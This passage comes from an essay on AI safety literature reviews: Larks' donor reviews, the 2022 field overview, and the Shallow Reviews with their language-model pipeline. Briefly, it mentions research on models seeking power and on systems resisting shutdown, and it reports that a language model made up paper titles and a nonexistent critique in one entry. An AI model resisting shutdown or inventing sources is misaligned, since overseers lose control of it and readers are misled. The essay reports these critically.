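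This evidence is thin. Some donors were grateful, and a reader of an early edition wrote that it dealt with exactly the problem they had been debating. But Linch's question covered both general benefit and specific decisions, so Larks' "some yes" doesn't show how many people gave differently. Nobody else in the thread named a donation that the reviews had changed. Still, some people wanted this kind of advice; one commenter gave the lack of an evaluator as a reason for not moving donations to long-term causes.

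The review's influence may also have been hard to see, because many donors give privately and Larks asked them to make up their own minds. Larks did ask readers to get in touch if the review had helped them decide.

### Why Larks stopped

The 2021 edition ended with an advert for a research assistant. Larks had less time and more organisations to cover, and was spending more of that time on gathering scattered facts and less on analysis. The assistant would email organisations, search their websites and fill in the spreadsheet.

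Conflicts of interest had also become a problem. In 2016 Larks had found Open Philanthropy's disclosures about its MIRI review painful to read because the reviewers had personal ties to the people they were reviewing. Larks' own ties were then few enough to list. By 2021 Larks had many, and another ethical obligation prevented disclosing them individually, so Larks told readers to assume a conflict with any organisation. Linch suggested marking each conflict as mild or serious, but Larks couldn't reveal even which organisations were involved, so donors couldn't tell which judgements to discount.

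In August 2022, Larks announced in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022) that there would be no edition that year and invited someone else to take over. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks was busy and had many conflicts. Larks had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

The remaining reason was that large funders had left small donors with little to decide. If Open Philanthropy or the FTX Foundation, then a major new funder, supported a large organisation, a small donation would almost entirely replace money the funder would otherwise have given. If these funders had rejected the organisation, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. If an organisation was too small for them to have heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help.

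Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated several of the same organisations, replied that the review could now do good by changing the large funders' minds. Sempere also suggested getting substantial help, such as a research assistant. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be worth more than ever because people in the field were making more decisions, although Larks' time had become more valuable too.

These replies make a convincing case about who the readers should have been. If small donors should usually defer to a few large funders, a mistake by those funders affects nearly everyone, so an independent check on them becomes more useful. Larks had already done some of this checking in 2021, looking up early recipients of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships and finding that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in three years. But Larks had also repeated Linch's point that nearly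 everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had either taken its money or might want to. The replies didn't solve this problem, or Larks' lack of time.

FTX and its foundation collapsed in November 2022, less than three months after the announcement. In the 2023 thread, Gooen wrote that money was becoming scarcer, so it might be a good time to try something different. Austin, a commenter with an address at the funding platform Manifund, was open to paying Larks for the past reviews and commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023, but the series ended with the 2021 edition.

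## Team-written reviews since 2022

### The 2022 overview

Shah's last issue and Larks' announcement both came in the summer of 2022. That year, Thomas and Eli (2022) tried to describe the whole field in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They wrote that there was a clear need for a good account of who was doing what, and that none existed. They spent about 75 hours on theirs. Thomas wrote about 85 percent of it, mostly while taking part in MATS.

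It opens with a table of 24 organisations, academic groups and smaller projects, listing the main problem each works on, its approach and its rough size. Longer entries then explain the approaches, and most end with an opinion. Shah's review had named nobody, but Thomas and Eli arranged theirs by name, so a newcomer who had heard of an organisation could look up what it did.

Their opinions depended on a few large assumptions, which they often stated as probabilities. One example is their criticism of CHAI's best-known proposal, an AI system that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want. Thomas was about 95 percent confident that deep learning, the method behind current AI, would lead to AI with general human-level abilities. Thomas thought the hard part would then be getting such a system to try to do what people want at all, which the proposal didn't address. Eli had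 a similar view but was less confident, giving a probability of more than 80 percent. Readers who doubt the assumption about deep learning can give this criticism less weight.

Thomas and Eli differed more about a project to test how close language models were to being able to seek power. Thomas thought there was about a 70 percent chance that models' abilities would jump too fast for such tests to help. Eli was very excited about the project, partly because there was so little evidence on how well models understood their own situation.

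They expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them. Comments led them to change at least two entries. They revised the one on the Center for AI Safety after an employee commented, and extended the one on the Center on Long-Term Risk after another comment.

### The Shallow Reviews

The longest-running successor is a yearly series that began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. Its lead author, Gavin, co-founded Arb Research, a consultancy that also does forecasting. The review starts from the premise that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing how they are allocated now. Most existing overviews of the field were too old to show this, and there was hardly any shared record of which ideas researchers had abandoned or renamed, or why.

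The basic unit is the research agenda, whereas Shah's was the argument and Larks's was the organisation. A typical entry has a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (the reason for expecting the work to help), some names, an estimate of full-time staff, the year's outputs, published critiques and the funders. In 2023, an agenda qualified if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. One researcher's $86,000 project therefore got the same kind of entry as the effort to reverse-engineer whole models, which had perhaps 80 people and many millions of dollars. The review was too long to read through, and Gavin advised most people to search it or skim the section on their own field.

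The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), came out on 29 December 2024. Its authors called it "shallow" because they specialized in almost none of the agendas and had spent about an hour on each. One researcher pointed out in the comments that their agenda was missing, though it had been in the 2023 edition, and an author restored the section. Readers can report omissions like this only if they know the work exists, so the comments are a better check on established agendas than on new ones.

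The time spent per entry rose to about two hours in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which is still very little for judging research. A commenter on the 2023 edition had written three critiques of other people's agendas, and each took something like 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly. The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas, so its entries would have taken roughly 140 hours, not counting the search for papers. At 100 hours each, they would have taken about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

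Researchers use sparse coding to try to break down the activity inside a model into parts that each stand for one understandable concept. The entry on this method estimates that 50 to 100 people work on it, and lists 44 outputs and five critiques. One critique is by a Google DeepMind team that got negative results with the method on practical tasks and gave it lower priority. That seems important for a newcomer choosing what to work on, but the entry gives only the title, so readers have to open the link to find out what the team tested. Readers also can't tell from the entry whether anyone has answered the critique. In 2020 Shah would probably have written a paragraph about it.

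Gavin's editorial for the 2025 edition grew to about 6,000 words and came out separately as *AI in 2025* (2025). Like Shah, Gavin chose to discuss arguments without reporting who held them. But the essay is largely about how much AI itself had improved, so it doesn't connect the 70 agendas to each other.

The team does offer another way to see connections, by guessing which core alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They took the list of problems from a 2023 post by the researcher davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, sorts the agendas by problem. It lists 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six under the tendency of capable systems to resist shutdown or modification. This could help a researcher or funder spot neglected problems, though it relies on the team's guesses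 and on one view of what the problems are.

### How people and language models made the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, other people's lists of links, conference pages and a year of Twitter. They write that they processed every arXiv paper on alignment, but this means only the papers that their search found. The search could easily have missed a relevant paper that used other terms and was by someone outside the 120.

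The team collected about 300 links by hand before deciding to build a pipeline, and has published the pipeline's code and data. Software gathered more than 3,000 candidate links. Language models then extracted details such as titles, removed links that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. Later the models helped with formatting. The team gave them one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

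The models' selection had systematic gaps, so people went through the remaining links again and reclassified them. The team had set the filter to keep doubtful cases, but a paper it wrongly removed would come back only if someone found it another way. The team also asked a model to revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, and tried automatic clustering, but neither worked well, so people decided what counted as an agenda. They divided the entries among themselves and looked for critiques through citations, links between posts and manual searches. Ten friends read the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

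The finished review has about 800 links by one of the team's counts and about 700 by another, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team attributed the increase to a growing field and a more thorough search. They estimated that the field was growing by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become only 360, so most of the increase must have come from the search, and the number of links is a poor measure of the field's growth.

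The editions are also hard to compare because their categories changed. In 2025 the main division, which had been between controlling models and understanding them, became one between studying them from outside and looking inside them. The team split and merged many agendas too, and wrote that the result was specific to that year. Anyone following one agenda from 2023 to 2025 therefore has to check whether its scope has changed. The review keeps a short "graveyard" of inactive work and a list of organisations that were active but had published nothing relevant that year.

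### An entry with invented papers

Soon after publication, someone from AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but overlooked alignment ideas, commented that all three papers listed in the entry on its work had titles that didn't exist. The links led to real work by the company with different titles. The entry also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which didn't exist either. Its web address contained "example-critique", as if someone had left a template unfilled. The commenter thought a language model had made up all four titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

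The team replaced the titles with those of three real papers. The corrected entry on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, contains no critique. When another reader asked how far AI had helped with the post, one of the authors replied that the team had written it entirely themselves, and pointed to the description of how they had used language models. That reply is hard to reconcile with the original AE Studio entry, and it doesn't explain how the replaced titles got in. Most likely, a model produced them while extracting details or formatting the entry, and nobody compared them with the linked pages.

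The three wrong titles, out of about 800, are only the ones that somebody reported, so the true error rate may be higher. Someone who knew the company's papers noticed them when reading the entry. Many other entries cover dozens of papers by unconnected groups, and nobody would recognise all of those.

The false critique did more harm than the titles, because readers who clicked on a title still reached the right paper, while those who skimmed the critiques would have believed that somebody had published an attack on AE Studio's approach. People also make mistakes, and in 2023 Gavin had expected more than ten inaccurate claims to remain in the first edition. But a person who misunderstands an agenda usually starts from something real, whereas these titles sounded plausible but did not exist. Expert review is a poor way to catch such errors, because experts check whether an entry makes sense.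 A simple program that opened every link and compared the page's title with the one in the review would probably have caught all four.

Language models helped the team look through ten times as many links as it had first collected by hand. But close supervision and dozens of readers did not prevent errors in facts that a machine could have checked exactly.

### Continuous and machine-written reviews

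The team expected that the field would eventually be too large for such a detailed list, even with help from language models. After publication, one of them told a reader that they were thinking of making the review real-time instead of annual, and would discuss it once they had recovered. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a real-time version. The 2026 edition wasn't out either, but if it follows the timing of the previous two, it isn't due until later in the month.

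Others have built parts of such a service. *The Guardrail* is a free website whose creator was overwhelmed by the number of possibly relevant papers on arXiv. Every day a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, picks out new papers that seem relevant to AI safety, sorts them into ten areas and summarises each abstract in a sentence or two. A weekly list ranks ten papers by significance and novelty. The creator says the model isn't perfect but catches most things.

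This alerts researchers to new papers, as the newsletter did, with a tiny fraction of the effort. However, the daily search covers only arXiv, so it misses theoretical work that appears only on the forums. A summary of an abstract also mostly repeats what the researchers say about their own paper, without opinions like Shah's to set against it. The weekly ranking is meant to go further, but if Flint couldn't tell which papers had mattered after several years, a ranking made in the week of publication deserves little trust.

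Longterm Wiki's *Technical AI Safety Research*, last updated in January 2026, has a summary labelled as the work of a language model, and scores of 66 for quality and 82 for importance. The summary divides the field into six major agendas and estimates that it has more than 500 researchers and $110–130 million a year in funding. The 2025 Shallow Review lists about 70 agendas, and estimates that more than 500 people work on one of them alone, the routine training that companies use to improve their models' behaviour. Both staff figures can be reasonable, because the total depends mostly on whether it includes those company teams, but someone who read only the wiki's summary would have no reason to suspect this.

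According to the wiki, active maintenance ended in May 2026. A language model can make it easy to write hundreds of pages, but each page becomes outdated as quickly as one a person wrote.

### Expert panels

Large panels take nearly the opposite approach, using many specialists to produce one text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, divides research by its role in making a system safe. One chapter covers risk assessment, including tests of systems, the systems' effects on society, loss of control and secure testing facilities. Another follows a system's development, from defining its purpose through building it to verifying that it works as specified.

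The panel was writing partly for governments, and put a list of research priorities by policy area before the main report. That list is more useful than 800 links to an official deciding what research to support, but less useful to a newcomer who wants to know what a particular group is doing or who disagrees with it. The part on designing and building systems is only about seven pages long, so it can't go through individual papers as the Shallow Review does.

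A consensus also has a different kind of authority, because a panel can assign each subject to people who know it, whereas Arb's team admitted that they were not specialists in most of what they described. But a text that many contributors have to accept is likely to concentrate on what they agree about. Shah's review was most valuable where it followed a disagreement through several replies, which a single author can do without anyone else's approval.

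Panels are also slow. The International AI Safety Report, a broader assessment of AI's abilities and risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, needed two updates between its 2025 edition and the end of that year. The 2025 Shallow Review refers readers to that report and to an earlier edition of the Singapore Consensus. It makes sense to use a panel report for the state of the evidence and the Shallow Review to find the papers and people behind it.

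### What donors have now

None of these reviews does what Larks did for donors. The 2023 Shallow Review mentions Larks' series but says that directing donations is not its own main aim. It suggests giving to MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund or the funding platform Manifund, or, for large amounts, to another grantmaker, Lightspeed, because donors can use specialist grantmakers for free. On this view, the field has no charity evaluator because grantmakers already do the evaluating. The advice is close to the choice Larks made in 2021. But donors still have to decide which grantmaker to trust, and a grantmaker doesn't have the same reasons as an independent reviewer to publish its doubts.

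The Shallow Reviews describe agendas, but money goes to organisations, so it is hard to say how much funding each agenda receives. In 2023 Gavin tried to list the resources behind each one. The entries for two separate agendas at Redwood Research both gave $5.3 million, the whole organisation's spending in the previous year. Adding up the entries would have counted that money twice, and readers couldn't tell what either agenda had cost. A year later, technicalities and colleagues still hoped to show funders what others had already funded and by how much, but reported that this "proves to be hard". The 2025 team didn't collate funding figures.

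The 2025 entries usually name the funders, which gives a donor some warning that a donation may displace other funding. But the donor can't see how much each funder gives or how long the researchers' reserves would last. The staff estimates are too vague to stand in for costs. For research on making freely downloadable models harder to misuse, the estimate is 10 to 100 people, so the cost per paper could vary by a factor of ten.

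Arb's funding would also make it harder to add recommendations. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant to update the 2023 review. At $50 an hour, that would pay for 100 hours, about what the commenter on the 2023 edition needed for one critique. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2025 edition and appears in many of its entries. Gavin lists it as a conflict of interest. This matters little in a list of papers, but if Arb started telling donors which agendas deserved money, it would have much the same problem as Larks.
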